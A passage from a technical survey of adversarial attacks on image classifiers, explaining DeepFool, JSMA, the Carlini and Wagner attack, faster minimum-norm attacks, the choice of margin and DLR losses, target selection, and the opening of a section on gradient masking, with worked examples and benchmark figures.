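The approximation was good enough to produce changes that people could hardly see. Szegedy and colleagues made AlexNet, an image network of the time, label 64 assorted photographs as ostriches with an average change of 0.0065 per pixel. For a softmax classifier of handwritten digits, training with a much stronger penalty on large weights raised the average change from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, but test error rose from 7.4 to 20 per cent.

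### DeepFool

For a linear classifier there is no need to search, because a formula gives the nearest point on the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built their attack on this fact. If the classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero. The shortest way there, measured by L2, is along $w$:

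$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

Suppose $w = (3, 4)$ and the score is 10. The length of $w$ is 5, so the distance is 10/5 = 2. The step is −(10/25) × (3, 4), or (−1.2, −1.6). The change to the first input lowers the score by 3.6 and the change to the second lowers it by 6.4, which brings it to zero. Under L-infinity, the smallest step would lower both inputs by the same amount, 10/7 or about 1.43.

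A network's score is not linear, so DeepFool uses the gradient at the current image in place of $w$, takes the step, and computes a new gradient at the resulting image. It repeats this until the label changes, usually in fewer than three steps. This is Newton's method for finding the zero of a function. Because the steps can end on the boundary without crossing it, DeepFool then multiplies the total change by 1.02. In the linear example, that takes the score to −0.2.

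With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary with the current class, and DeepFool steps towards the nearest. It estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the two logits by the length of the difference between their gradients. If the picture has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, and the gradient differences have lengths of 0.5 for dog and 4 for fox, the estimated distances are 1/0.5 = 2 to the dog boundary and 2/4 = 0.5 to the fox boundary. DeepFool therefore steps towards fox, even though fox has a lower logit than dog.

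DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. Each step moves to the boundary point nearest the current image, which may not be the one nearest the original, and the method stops as soon as the label is wrong.

DeepFool found changes about as small as L-BFGS did, in much less time. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average L2 change was 2.3 per cent of the image's L2 norm with DeepFool and 2.4 per cent with L-BFGS. DeepFool took about 1.1 seconds per image, and L-BFGS took more than 50. FGSM needed a change of 12 per cent, but the comparison is unfair because FGSM is designed for L-infinity, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave every image the same budget, large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of them. When they measured by L-infinity, FGSM's change was about three times DeepFool's on that network.

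A rough estimate of the smallest change that alters the label can give a misleading picture of robustness. "DeepFool: A Simple and Accurate Method to Fool Deep Neural Networks" describes an experiment in which a network was trained further on FGSM images and its robustness was tracked with both FGSM and DeepFool. FGSM exaggerated the improvement and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass through the data, which DeepFool detected.

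### Changing as few pixels as possible

An L0 attack has to choose which pixels to change as well as how to change them. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which chooses pixels greedily. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The attacker uses it to estimate how brightening a given pixel would affect the target class and all the other classes combined.

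A useful pixel raises the target and lowers the rest. Few pixels do both, so JSMA looks for pairs. For pixels $p$ and $q$ and target $t$, it computes

$$\alpha = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

and picks the pair with the largest $-\alpha\beta$ among those with α positive and β negative. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has derivatives of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes, while another has −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel qualifies alone, since the first slightly helps the other classes and the second slightly hurts the target. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which makes them an excellent pair.

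JSMA sets both pixels to full brightness, removes them from the list of candidates so that they can't be changed again, recomputes the Jacobian and picks the next pair. On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues tried to turn 30,000 digits into each of the nine other digits, changing at most 14.5 per cent of the pixels. They succeeded in 97.1 per cent of the 270,000 attempts, changing an average of about 32 of the 784 pixels. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7 per cent of the time.

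These changes are few but large, and people can see them. Volunteers correctly read 95.3 per cent of unaltered digits and about 90 per cent of digits with up to 14.29 per cent of their pixels altered. When more pixels were altered, they correctly read 71 per cent.

JSMA searches over pairs of pixels, which took too much computation to run on ImageNet. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels. The Inception v3 network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers, and Carlini and Wagner estimated that searching all pairs of these would take 2³⁶ operations, about 69 billion, at every step of the attack. When they searched single pixels instead, the success rate fell sharply. They recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image, but because the limit was computation, this isn't evidence that the network could resist sparse changes.

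### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method and reworked each part of it. Their L2 attack minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $x'$ is the altered image and $z$ its logits. Here $c$ multiplies the goal function instead of the distance, so a larger $c$ makes the attack more aggressive, the reverse of its role in the L-BFGS version.

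When κ is zero, the goal function $f$ is the amount by which the target class's logit falls below the highest other logit. Once the target's logit matches or exceeds that value, $f$ stays at zero, so the attacker gains nothing by raising the logit further and only has to reduce the distance from the original input. Carlini and Wagner chose this function after comparing seven candidates.

For the linear classifier with $w = (3, 4)$ and a score of 10, the attacker minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2$ plus $c$ times the score, with negative scores counted as zero. At $c$ = 0.4 the best change is (−0.6, −0.8), which only lowers the score to 5, so the attack fails. At $c$ = 0.8 it is (−1.2, −1.6), which reaches the same point on the boundary as DeepFool's formula. Any larger $c$ gives the same change, because the score term stays at zero beyond the boundary.

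In a network, if $c$ is too large, the first steps of gradient descent follow the fastest route to the target class and almost ignore the distance, so the search can settle on a distant part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest $c$ that succeeds. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while those above 1 always worked but gave larger changes. The smallest successful $c$ gave a distance within 5 per cent of the best achievable 70 per cent of the time, and within 30 per cent 98 per cent of the time.

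**Keeping pixels valid.** The attack also has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step interferes with optimisers that use momentum, such as Adam, because it moves the image to a point that the optimiser did not choose. Carlini and Wagner instead give each pixel a new variable $u_i$, which can be any number, and set

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(u_i) + 1\big)$$

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value stays between 0 and 1 and Adam can adjust $u$ freely. A $u_i$ of 0 gives mid-grey, 1 gives 0.88, and 3 gives 0.998. In their own tests with the goal function they chose, the new variable did about as well as clipping after every step, with mean L2 distances of 1.94 and 1.95 respectively on MNIST for the easiest target.

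The complete procedure for one image and one target class is:

1. Choose a value of $c$ and convert the image to the variables $u$.
2. Run Adam on the sum of the two terms, for up to 10,000 steps in the original experiments.
3. If the result has the target label, record its distance and try a smaller $c$. Otherwise try a larger one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 20 times in the original experiments, and keep the closest success.
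5. Round the pixels to whole brightness levels. If that spoils the attack, adjust one pixel value at a time until it works again.

The attacker can also start from several random points near the image, no farther away than the closest success so far.

The **confidence parameter** κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed every other logit before the goal function stops falling. With κ = 5, the function keeps falling until the lead reaches 5. A larger κ produces a larger change to the image and a more confident error, which is useful when the attacker wants the image to fool another network as well. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 to measure distances.

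Gradient descent can't reduce the number of changed pixels, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. After each success, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of the goal function at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributed. It restores the pixel with the lowest estimate to its original value, keeps that pixel fixed from then on, and starts the next run from the previous solution. It stops when the L2 attack fails on the remaining pixels. JSMA instead starts with an empty set and adds pixels.

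The L-infinity norm gives a poor gradient because it depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the penalty reduces only the first change. The second can then grow until it is the larger, and the search alternates between them. For their L-infinity attack, Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a sum over all pixels of the amount by which each change exceeds a threshold τ. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% whenever every change is below it. The attack ends when it can no longer bring every change below the threshold.

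### How much closer it gets

Carlini and Wagner compared all three versions with the earlier attacks. The table gives the mean distance for the easiest wrong class, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. For JSMA, it shows the better of two variants.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini and Wagner | 8.5 | 5.9 | 48 |
| L0 | JSMA | 17 | 20 | failed |
| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
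| L2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L-infinity | Carlini and Wagner | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| L-infinity | FGSM | 0.22 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| L-infinity | Basic iterative method | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |

The L2 result on CIFAR-10 is the most striking. Anyone who had measured that network with DeepFool would have thought it five times as robust as it was. (The absolute numbers are a little low, because the network got about a fifth of the images wrong to begin with, and by Carlini and Wagner's definition these need no change at all.)

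Under L-infinity, the new attack had little advantage. The basic iterative method even found smaller changes on CIFAR-10, although Carlini and Wagner state that their attacks are never worse. The new attack's advantage was larger for harder targets. To move an ImageNet picture to the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, it needed an average L-infinity change of 0.01, compared with 0.03 for the iterative method, while FGSM never succeeded.

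Carlini and Wagner's L2 and L-infinity attacks improved on earlier ones but were typically 10 to 100 times slower. None took more than a few minutes per image.

### Faster minimum-norm attacks

Later methods are designed to reach similar distances with far fewer steps. Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack, or FAB, uses DeepFool's linear approximation but also biases each step towards the original image. It finds the points on the approximate boundary nearest to the current image and to the original, then moves to a weighted average of the two points.

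Suppose the original image in the linear example is at (0, 0) and the search has reached (−2, 0). DeepFool would move to the nearest boundary point, (−2.48, −0.64), which is 2.56 from the original. The boundary point nearest the original is (−1.2, −1.6), at a distance of 2. FAB with a weight of 0.1 on the original moves to about (−2.35, −0.74), at a distance of 2.46. The weight is small because the approximation uses the gradient at the current image and becomes less reliable farther from it.

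When the label changes, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there, so it follows the boundary inwards and finds smaller and smaller changes. It then refines the smallest change it found with a short search along the line to the original.

Croce and Hein compared attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five L2 budgets each. Average robust accuracy, which is lower under a stronger attack, was 56.1 per cent under DeepFool, 45.1 under Carlini and Wagner's attack, 44.9 under PGD with 100 restarts, and 36.4 under FAB with 10 restarts. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB took about 20 minutes, Carlini and Wagner's attack about an hour, and PGD almost nine hours, because it had to run separately for each budget. On larger ImageNet images, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB under both L2 and L-infinity. FAB also needs the gradient of every logit, which takes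 a lot of computation with 1,000 classes, so Croce and Hein added a version that targets one likely wrong class at a time.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Roli and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simpler attack, the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which resembles PGD with a budget that changes as the attack runs. Each iteration takes a gradient step towards misclassification and projects the result into the current budget. The budget keeps shrinking while the image is misclassified. FMN works for L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 and L-infinity. *HO-FMN* (2024) adds an automatic search for the attack's settings. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) also adapts its budget, but works only for L2.

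The penalty method is also still in use. *MiniFool* (2025) applies it to physics data, combining a distance term with a term for the classifier's score, and accounts for the measurement uncertainty of each quantity.

Cinà and colleagues compared these attacks on equal terms, allowing each a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each attack by how close its distances came, over all budgets, to the smallest that any attack in the benchmark had found. A score of 100 means that it matched the smallest distance on every image. These are the L2 scores on three CIFAR-10 networks, using implementations from two software libraries, AdvLib and Foolbox:

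| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Defence that obscures gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98 | 97 | 83 |
| FMN | 98 | 96 | 81 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96 | 94 | 79 |
| FAB | 97 | 96 | 1 |
| DeepFool | 67 | 50 | 1 |
| APGD | 97 | 96 | 96 |

On the first two networks, every attack except DeepFool came close to the smallest known distances. Carlini and Wagner's attack did so with a small fraction of the steps it had in 2016. On the third network, FAB and DeepFool still changed almost every label, but the perturbations were far larger than necessary. Croce and Hein describe FAB as robust to gradient masking, arguing mainly that rescaling the logits doesn't affect it, but this doesn't help if the gradients point in the wrong direction.

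APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, is a fixed-budget attack. Cinà and colleagues turned it into a minimum-norm attack by doubling or halving the budget until they had bracketed the smallest one that worked, then narrowing the range. It tied for the best L2 score averaged over all five CIFAR-10 networks, and under L-infinity it beat every attack designed to minimise the change. So the quality of the search matters more than whether the attack is designed for a fixed budget or for the smallest change. The best attacks mostly used steps whose length did not depend on the size of the gradient and shortened them as the attack went on. A specialised method had a clear lead only under L0, where σ-zero scored 98 against 85 for FMN.

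The choice of software library mattered as much as the choice of attack. On the undefended network, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack scored 96 in one library and 65 in another, and FMN scored 98 in one and 66 in another. An evaluator using the weaker version would overestimate the network's robustness and see no sign of the error.

No attack averaged 100 in any norm, so each missed some smaller changes that another attack found. Since every distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the smallest one that changes the label, an evaluator can run several attacks and keep the smallest result for each image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) builds its robustness tests on such ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. It also allows runs that aim at a particular wrong class and counts any misclassification they produce, even into a different class, since the target only guides the search.

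## Which output quantity to push: loss, chosen class or margin

Most fixed-budget attacks raise the cross-entropy loss on the correct class, but a higher loss does not always mean an error. In the earlier cat example, the network was right at a loss of 0.92 and wrong at 0.80. This can happen because the loss depends only on the correct class's probability, and the network is wrong only when another class has a higher one.

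A loss below log 2 always means that the classifier's answer is right. With $K$ classes, a loss above log $K$ means that the answer is wrong, because the correct class has a probability below $1/K$ and some other class must have a higher one. Between these two values, the answer could be right or wrong. This uncertain range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 with ten classes, and from 0.69 to 6.91 with a thousand.

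Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, explain why a loss that suits training may not suit an attack. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Lowering the bound in training forces the error down, but an attacker can raise the bound while the error stays at zero. In their example, the attacker can reach either of two outputs. In the first, all the classes have nearly equal probability, with the correct one slightly ahead. In the second, the correct class has just under half the probability and a single wrong class has just over half. With a thousand classes, the losses are about 6.9 and 0.7, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first output, even though only the second is misclassified.

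*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with two-dimensional inputs and an L2 budget of 0.8. The change that maximises the loss moves the input straight up and leaves the predicted label correct, while a diagonal change of the same length causes a misclassification.

In real networks too, an image with a higher loss can be classified correctly while one with a lower loss is misclassified. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, show two altered versions of one picture, both within 8/255 of the original. The first has a loss of 1.196, but the network still labels it correctly, giving the correct class a probability of 30 per cent and the runner-up 20 per cent. The second has a loss of 1.057 but is mislabelled, with 35 per cent for the correct class and 57 per cent for a wrong one. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD failed on 190 test images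 where Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded, and PGD's failures had a mean loss 0.105 higher than the other attack's successes. Liu and colleagues put the frequency of such cases at 1.5 to 3 per cent. PGD also succeeds on some images where Carlini and Wagner's attack fails. On another network, only Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 1.57 per cent of the images, and only PGD succeeded on 1.84 per cent.

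### Where each goal pushes the logits

An untargeted attacker can raise the cross-entropy on the correct class or raise the largest wrong logit relative to the correct one. A targeted attacker lowers the cross-entropy on a chosen class, which raises that class's probability. (This last goal also applies to next-token prediction, where the classes are the pieces of text that could come next.)

Take a network with logits of 2, 1.5 and −3, where the first class is correct. The probabilities are about 0.62, 0.38 and 0.004. The table shows how strongly each goal pushes each logit, with a plus sign for up:

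| Goal | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cross-entropy on class 1 | −0.380 | +0.376 | +0.004 |
| Lower the cross-entropy on class 3 | −0.620 | −0.376 | +0.996 |
| Raise the largest wrong logit relative to class 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Raising the loss and shrinking the margin push in almost the same direction here. The targeted goal of raising class 3 also pushes class 2 down, although class 2 is only half a unit behind the correct class and class 3 is five units behind. An attacker who needs class 3 has to do this, because class 2 would otherwise win. But if any error would do, pushing class 2 down works against what looks like the easiest one.

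Raising the cross-entropy loss and shrinking the margin push the logits in different directions when several wrong classes have similar probabilities. If the true class has probability 0.40 and two wrong classes have 0.30 each, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits is −0.60, +0.30 and +0.30, so it pushes both wrong classes up equally, while the margin gradient pushes up only one of them.

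### Saturation

In terms of the input, the gradient of the cross-entropy on the correct class $y$ is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x z_j \;-\; (1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y$$

As the network becomes more confident, $1-p_y$ and every other $p_j$ shrink towards zero together. In exact arithmetic this would not hurt FGSM or PGD under L-infinity, since they use only the sign of the gradient. But most networks run in single precision, which rounds each number to fit in 32 bits. When the correct logit leads by more than about 17 (about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic), $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 and the second term vanishes. The gradient still raises the wrong logits, but it no longer lowers the correct one, so it points in the wrong direction. At a lead of roughly 100 in single precision, the remaining probabilities also round to zero, so the whole gradient is zero and the attack stops changing the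 image.

A network's loss gradient can be close to zero without the network being any more robust. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves all the predictions unchanged but turns a lead of 2 into a lead of 20. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried dividing the logits by a constant on a defended CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and a hundred steps of PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits made the same attack work far better.

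### The margin and DLR losses

The margin loss is the margin with its sign reversed:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score. It is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong, so a positive margin always means an error, while a high loss may not. Robey and colleagues prove that maximising the margin over all allowed changes is equivalent to finding a change that causes an error. If the maximum is positive, the change that reaches it is an adversarial example, and otherwise none exists within the budget. The proof applies to the true maximum, which a gradient search may not reach.

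The margin loss also avoids the softmax. Its push on the two logits is always −1 and +1, however far apart they are. Its value does change when someone rescales the logits, however, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle still spoil the gradient. They therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss,

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

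where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. As *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) sets out, both losses are negative for correct answers and zero or more for errors.

For logits of 2, 1.5 and −3, the DLR loss is −0.5/5 = −0.1, and multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change it. If the third logit is 1.4 instead of −3, the margin stays at 0.5 but the loss falls to −0.5/0.6, or about −0.83. So the attacker can raise the loss by widening the gap between the highest wrong class and the other wrong classes, which makes a change of label more likely.

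A targeted version needs a different denominator. Its numerator is the correct logit minus the target's. With the original denominator, the numerator and denominator would be equal if the target ranked third, and the loss would be constant at −1 with zero gradient. Croce and Hein replace $z_{(3)}$ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, so this version needs at least four classes.

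*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports a case where attacking with the cross-entropy loss failed. The researchers attacked one of their networks with APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, at an L-infinity budget of 255/255. That budget lets an attacker turn any image into any other, so a perfect attack would fool any classifier that can give more than one answer. Yet some accuracy remained, even after extensive tuning. They then switched to a "modified DLR loss", which has no denominator and is therefore the plain margin loss.

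Another fix is to rescale the logits before applying cross-entropy. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the logits by Δ, the gap between the two largest, and multiplies them by a constant $T$. It treats Δ as a fixed number in the backward pass. With $T = 1$, logits of 40, 20 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, which are far from saturating the softmax.

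An earlier version of the method used $T = 1$ because it worked. Yu and colleagues instead derive the $T$ that minimises the worst rounding error relative to the size of the gradient, with separate analyses for targeted and untargeted attacks before and after they succeed. With only two classes and an attack that has not yet succeeded, the main term of the gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{T}{\Delta\,(1+e^{T})}$$

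This is largest at $T$ of about 1.28, but $T = 1$ gives 97 per cent of that maximum, so in this simple case theory adds little to the earlier choice. They report stronger attacks than with cross-entropy, margin or DLR losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They object that the margin and DLR losses use only a few of the logits.

### How much the choice matters

Carlini and Wagner chose the goal function for their minimum-norm attack by running seven candidates with the same optimiser on 1,000 images. All seven were targeted. The table shows the success rate and the mean L2 change on MNIST for four of them, for the easiest and the hardest wrong class:

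| Goal function | Easiest: success | Easiest: change | Hardest: success | Hardest: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the target | 100% | 2.46 | 100% | 7.76 |
| Gap between the top two probabilities | 80% | 4.55 | 18% | 2.93 |
| Target's shortfall from a probability of one half | 86% | 5.01 | 24% | 3.55 |
| Gap between the logits | 100% | 1.94 | 100% | 6.03 |

(In the second and fourth rows, the gap is between the target and the highest other class.)

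The averages cover only successful attacks, so the small changes in the last column for the two probability goals come from the few images that were easy to fool. Carlini and Wagner report a threefold difference in quality between the best and worst functions and call cross-entropy the worst. In these figures, however, cross-entropy always worked and needed changes just over a quarter larger than the logit gap did, while the probability goals often failed.

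They blame the constant $c$, which weighs the goal against the distance. The target's probability hardly responds to small changes near the original image, so $c$ has to be enormous before the attack starts to change the image. The slope then grows rapidly, and a $c$ about a million times too large makes the distance term negligible. For the goal based on the target's shortfall, the average constant was about a million.

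The explanation fits the probability goals but fits cross-entropy less well. The logarithm in cross-entropy cancels the flatness, which is why the push on the unlikely class 3 in the earlier example was 0.996. Another of the seven functions also used the logarithm of the target's probability and did nearly as well as the logit gap, so it is unclear why cross-entropy needed larger changes.

Croce and Hein made a broader comparison under a fixed budget. They attacked 43 networks that other researchers had defended against L-infinity changes, using each loss with the same number of steps and restarts. These are the average robust accuracies, where lower means a stronger attack:

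| Search method | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, best fixed step size | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |
| APGD | 54.00 | 49.46 | 48.53 |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by 4 to 5.5 points, and the better search method lowered it by 1 or 2. The margin and DLR losses were close on average, but on individual networks the margin loss was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better. On networks defended against L2 changes, the choice of loss made very little difference.

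The effect differs greatly between networks, which the averages don't show. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, APGD left an accuracy of 44.8 per cent with cross-entropy and 44.3 per cent with the targeted DLR loss. On the network with the oversized logits, the figures were 79.7 and 41.2 per cent. On a network from Pang and colleagues, who had changed the training loss, they were 89.5 and 0.0 per cent. The cross-entropy attack had one run per image and the DLR attack had nine, one for each target class, but the extra runs can hardly explain gaps as large as the last two. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have ranked the last network as the most robust of the three.

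Cross-entropy did better than DLR against defences that add randomness to the network, leaving a lower accuracy in all nine tests, by about half a percentage point to more than five. With these defences, an input that has just crossed the decision boundary may be classified correctly again on the next random draw. Cross-entropy keeps lowering the correct class's probability after the crossing, which makes the error more likely to persist on later draws.

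Liu and colleagues' sequential difference maximization (SDM) attack first lowers the correct class's probability for a few steps. It then maximises the difference between the largest wrong probability and the correct one, while suppressing the second-largest probability, then the third, and so on. This concentrates the correct class's lost probability on one wrong class instead of spreading it over several. SDM failed on 20 of the 190 images on which PGD had failed and Carlini and Wagner's attack had succeeded.

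The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that a network got wrong at a budget of 8/255. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images.

| Attack | Standard adversarial training | MART |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55 | 48.47 |
| APGD | 57.28 | 49.37 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 56.28 | 53.70 |
| SDM | 58.79 | 54.43 |
| AutoAttack | 58.70 | 55.10 |

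SDM gains six points over PGD on the second network, but Carlini and Wagner's older attack gains five. SDM's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation. Over eight defended networks, it used 15 to 20 per cent of AutoAttack's computation, and its average success rate was 0.25 points lower. Liu and colleagues state that SDM beat PGD, APGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack at every budget, but APGD is slightly ahead in their own figures for CIFAR-10 from 16/255 upwards. They had to find the number of stages and steps by trial and error, and they expect that other networks may need new settings.

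### Choosing the target

Forcing a classifier to choose a particular wrong class takes a larger change to the input than causing just any error. When Carlini and Wagner tested attacks on MNIST using the logit gap, the mean L2 change was 1.94 for the easiest wrong class, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how image size affects the extra change that a targeted attack needs compared with an untargeted one. They shrank photographs from three collections to four sizes, ranging from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, trained networks at each size, and recorded the change needed to fool the most robust network on 90 per cent of the images. The L2 ratios given here are the square roots of their mean squared error ratios. On pictures of food, a targeted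 attack needed an L2 change 1.89 times as large as an untargeted one at the smallest size and 1.62 times as large at the largest. For the hardest target class, the ratios were 2.3 and 2.1.

The comparison is cleanest for the food pictures, where the most robust network had the same design and defence at every size. The average ratio fell from 1.95 to 1.50 on seed photographs, but the design changed after the smallest size. On AI-generated pictures, the ratio fell from 1.86 to 1.51 and then rose to 1.97.

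Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that the ratio approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows. The theorem assumes that every class takes up at least a fixed share of the space of possible images, and that no class is packed too densely into a small part of it. Their measurements suggest that real image classes occupy a rapidly shrinking volume as resolution rises, which undermines the second assumption. The evidence that the ratio falls toward 1 therefore comes mainly from their experiments.

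An attacker who would accept any error can still gain from choosing a target, even the least likely class, which Kurakin and colleagues recommended for one-step attacks. When a network is very confident in the correct answer, the untargeted cross-entropy gradient vanishes, but the targeted one still pushes the correct logit down and the target's logit up at nearly full strength. It fades only after the target has overtaken the correct class. This may help to explain why, on Kurakin and colleagues' undefended ImageNet network, many steps towards the least likely class reduced accuracy far more than many steps raising the loss.

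The most thorough option is to try every wrong class. Robey and colleagues' attack, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate search for each one, raising its logit relative to the correct class's, and keeps the change that works best. On well-defended CIFAR-10 networks, BETA matched AutoAttack. It needs nine searches per image with ten classes and 999 with ImageNet's thousand.

Croce and Hein compromise by targeting the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Outside MNIST, this gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted DLR loss on all but one of the networks they tested. The difference was 1.8 points on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 4.3 on an ImageNet network, and as much as 12.5 on others. On MNIST the untargeted version was usually slightly better. Part of the targeted attack's advantage elsewhere may come from extra computation, since the untargeted attack had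 only five restarts. But an untargeted attack also tends to push toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, even if that class cannot become the prediction within the perturbation budget.

The nine highest logits are not always the nine closest classes. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir proposed a better ranking in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024). For each wrong class $i$ they compute

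$$\frac{z_y - z_i}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_i\|_2}$$

and attack the classes with the smallest values first. The numerator is how far the class has to catch up, and the denominator is how fast it can do so. This is DeepFool's estimate of the distance to each boundary, but DeepFool recomputes it at every step and MALT uses it once, at the original image, to choose targets. MALT scores the 100 classes with the highest logits and then runs APGD with the targeted DLR loss on the best nine. In two ImageNet examples, it succeeded with the classes that had the 18th and 52nd highest logits, which AutoAttack's targeted attacks never try.

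A single ranking works only if the gradients don't change too much on the way to the adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues prove that the gradients of certain two-layer networks change little when the input moves at right angles to a flat subspace containing all the training data. They also found that the logits of large defended networks closely followed a straight-line prediction for most images, but less closely for one image on which AutoAttack had failed.

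On nine defended networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did and on a few more, lowering robust accuracy by between 0 and 0.07 percentage points. It was about 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100 and five times as fast on ImageNet. The tiny gain in success suggests that AutoAttack had rarely failed because of its choice of targets. Ranking all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 made no difference on the one network where Melamed and colleagues tried it. Replacing APGD with the targeted FAB attack, with MALT still choosing the targets, raised that network's robust accuracy from 59.84 to 60.64 per cent, a larger change than better targeting had made on any of the nine networks.

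## When gradients mislead, and how robustness is measured now

An attack can fail because of a weak search, a badly chosen goal, or gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't help find them. Designers of defences have often caused gradient masking by accident and mistaken the attack's failure for robustness.

### How a defence spoils the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, trace gradient masking to operations with no useful derivative, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode.

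Rounding has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest quarter before classifying the image, and the correct class's score is three times the rounded value of one pixel. A value of 0.42 becomes 0.5, which gives a score of 1.5. A tiny change to the pixel doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. But if the pixel drops by 0.05 to 0.37, it rounds to 0.25 and the score halves.

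A defence can also behave differently each time it runs, for instance by resizing the image by a random amount or switching off random hidden units. The attacker then computes the gradient for one random draw, but the network makes its next prediction with another.

Long computations can make gradients vanish or explode, because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive steps. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, about 10⁻³⁰ of it remains, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. Defences that clean an image by running a generative network over it many times are prone to this. A saturated softmax can also make the gradient vanish in a single step.

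### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, who had also devised JSMA, proposed a defence of the saturated kind in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

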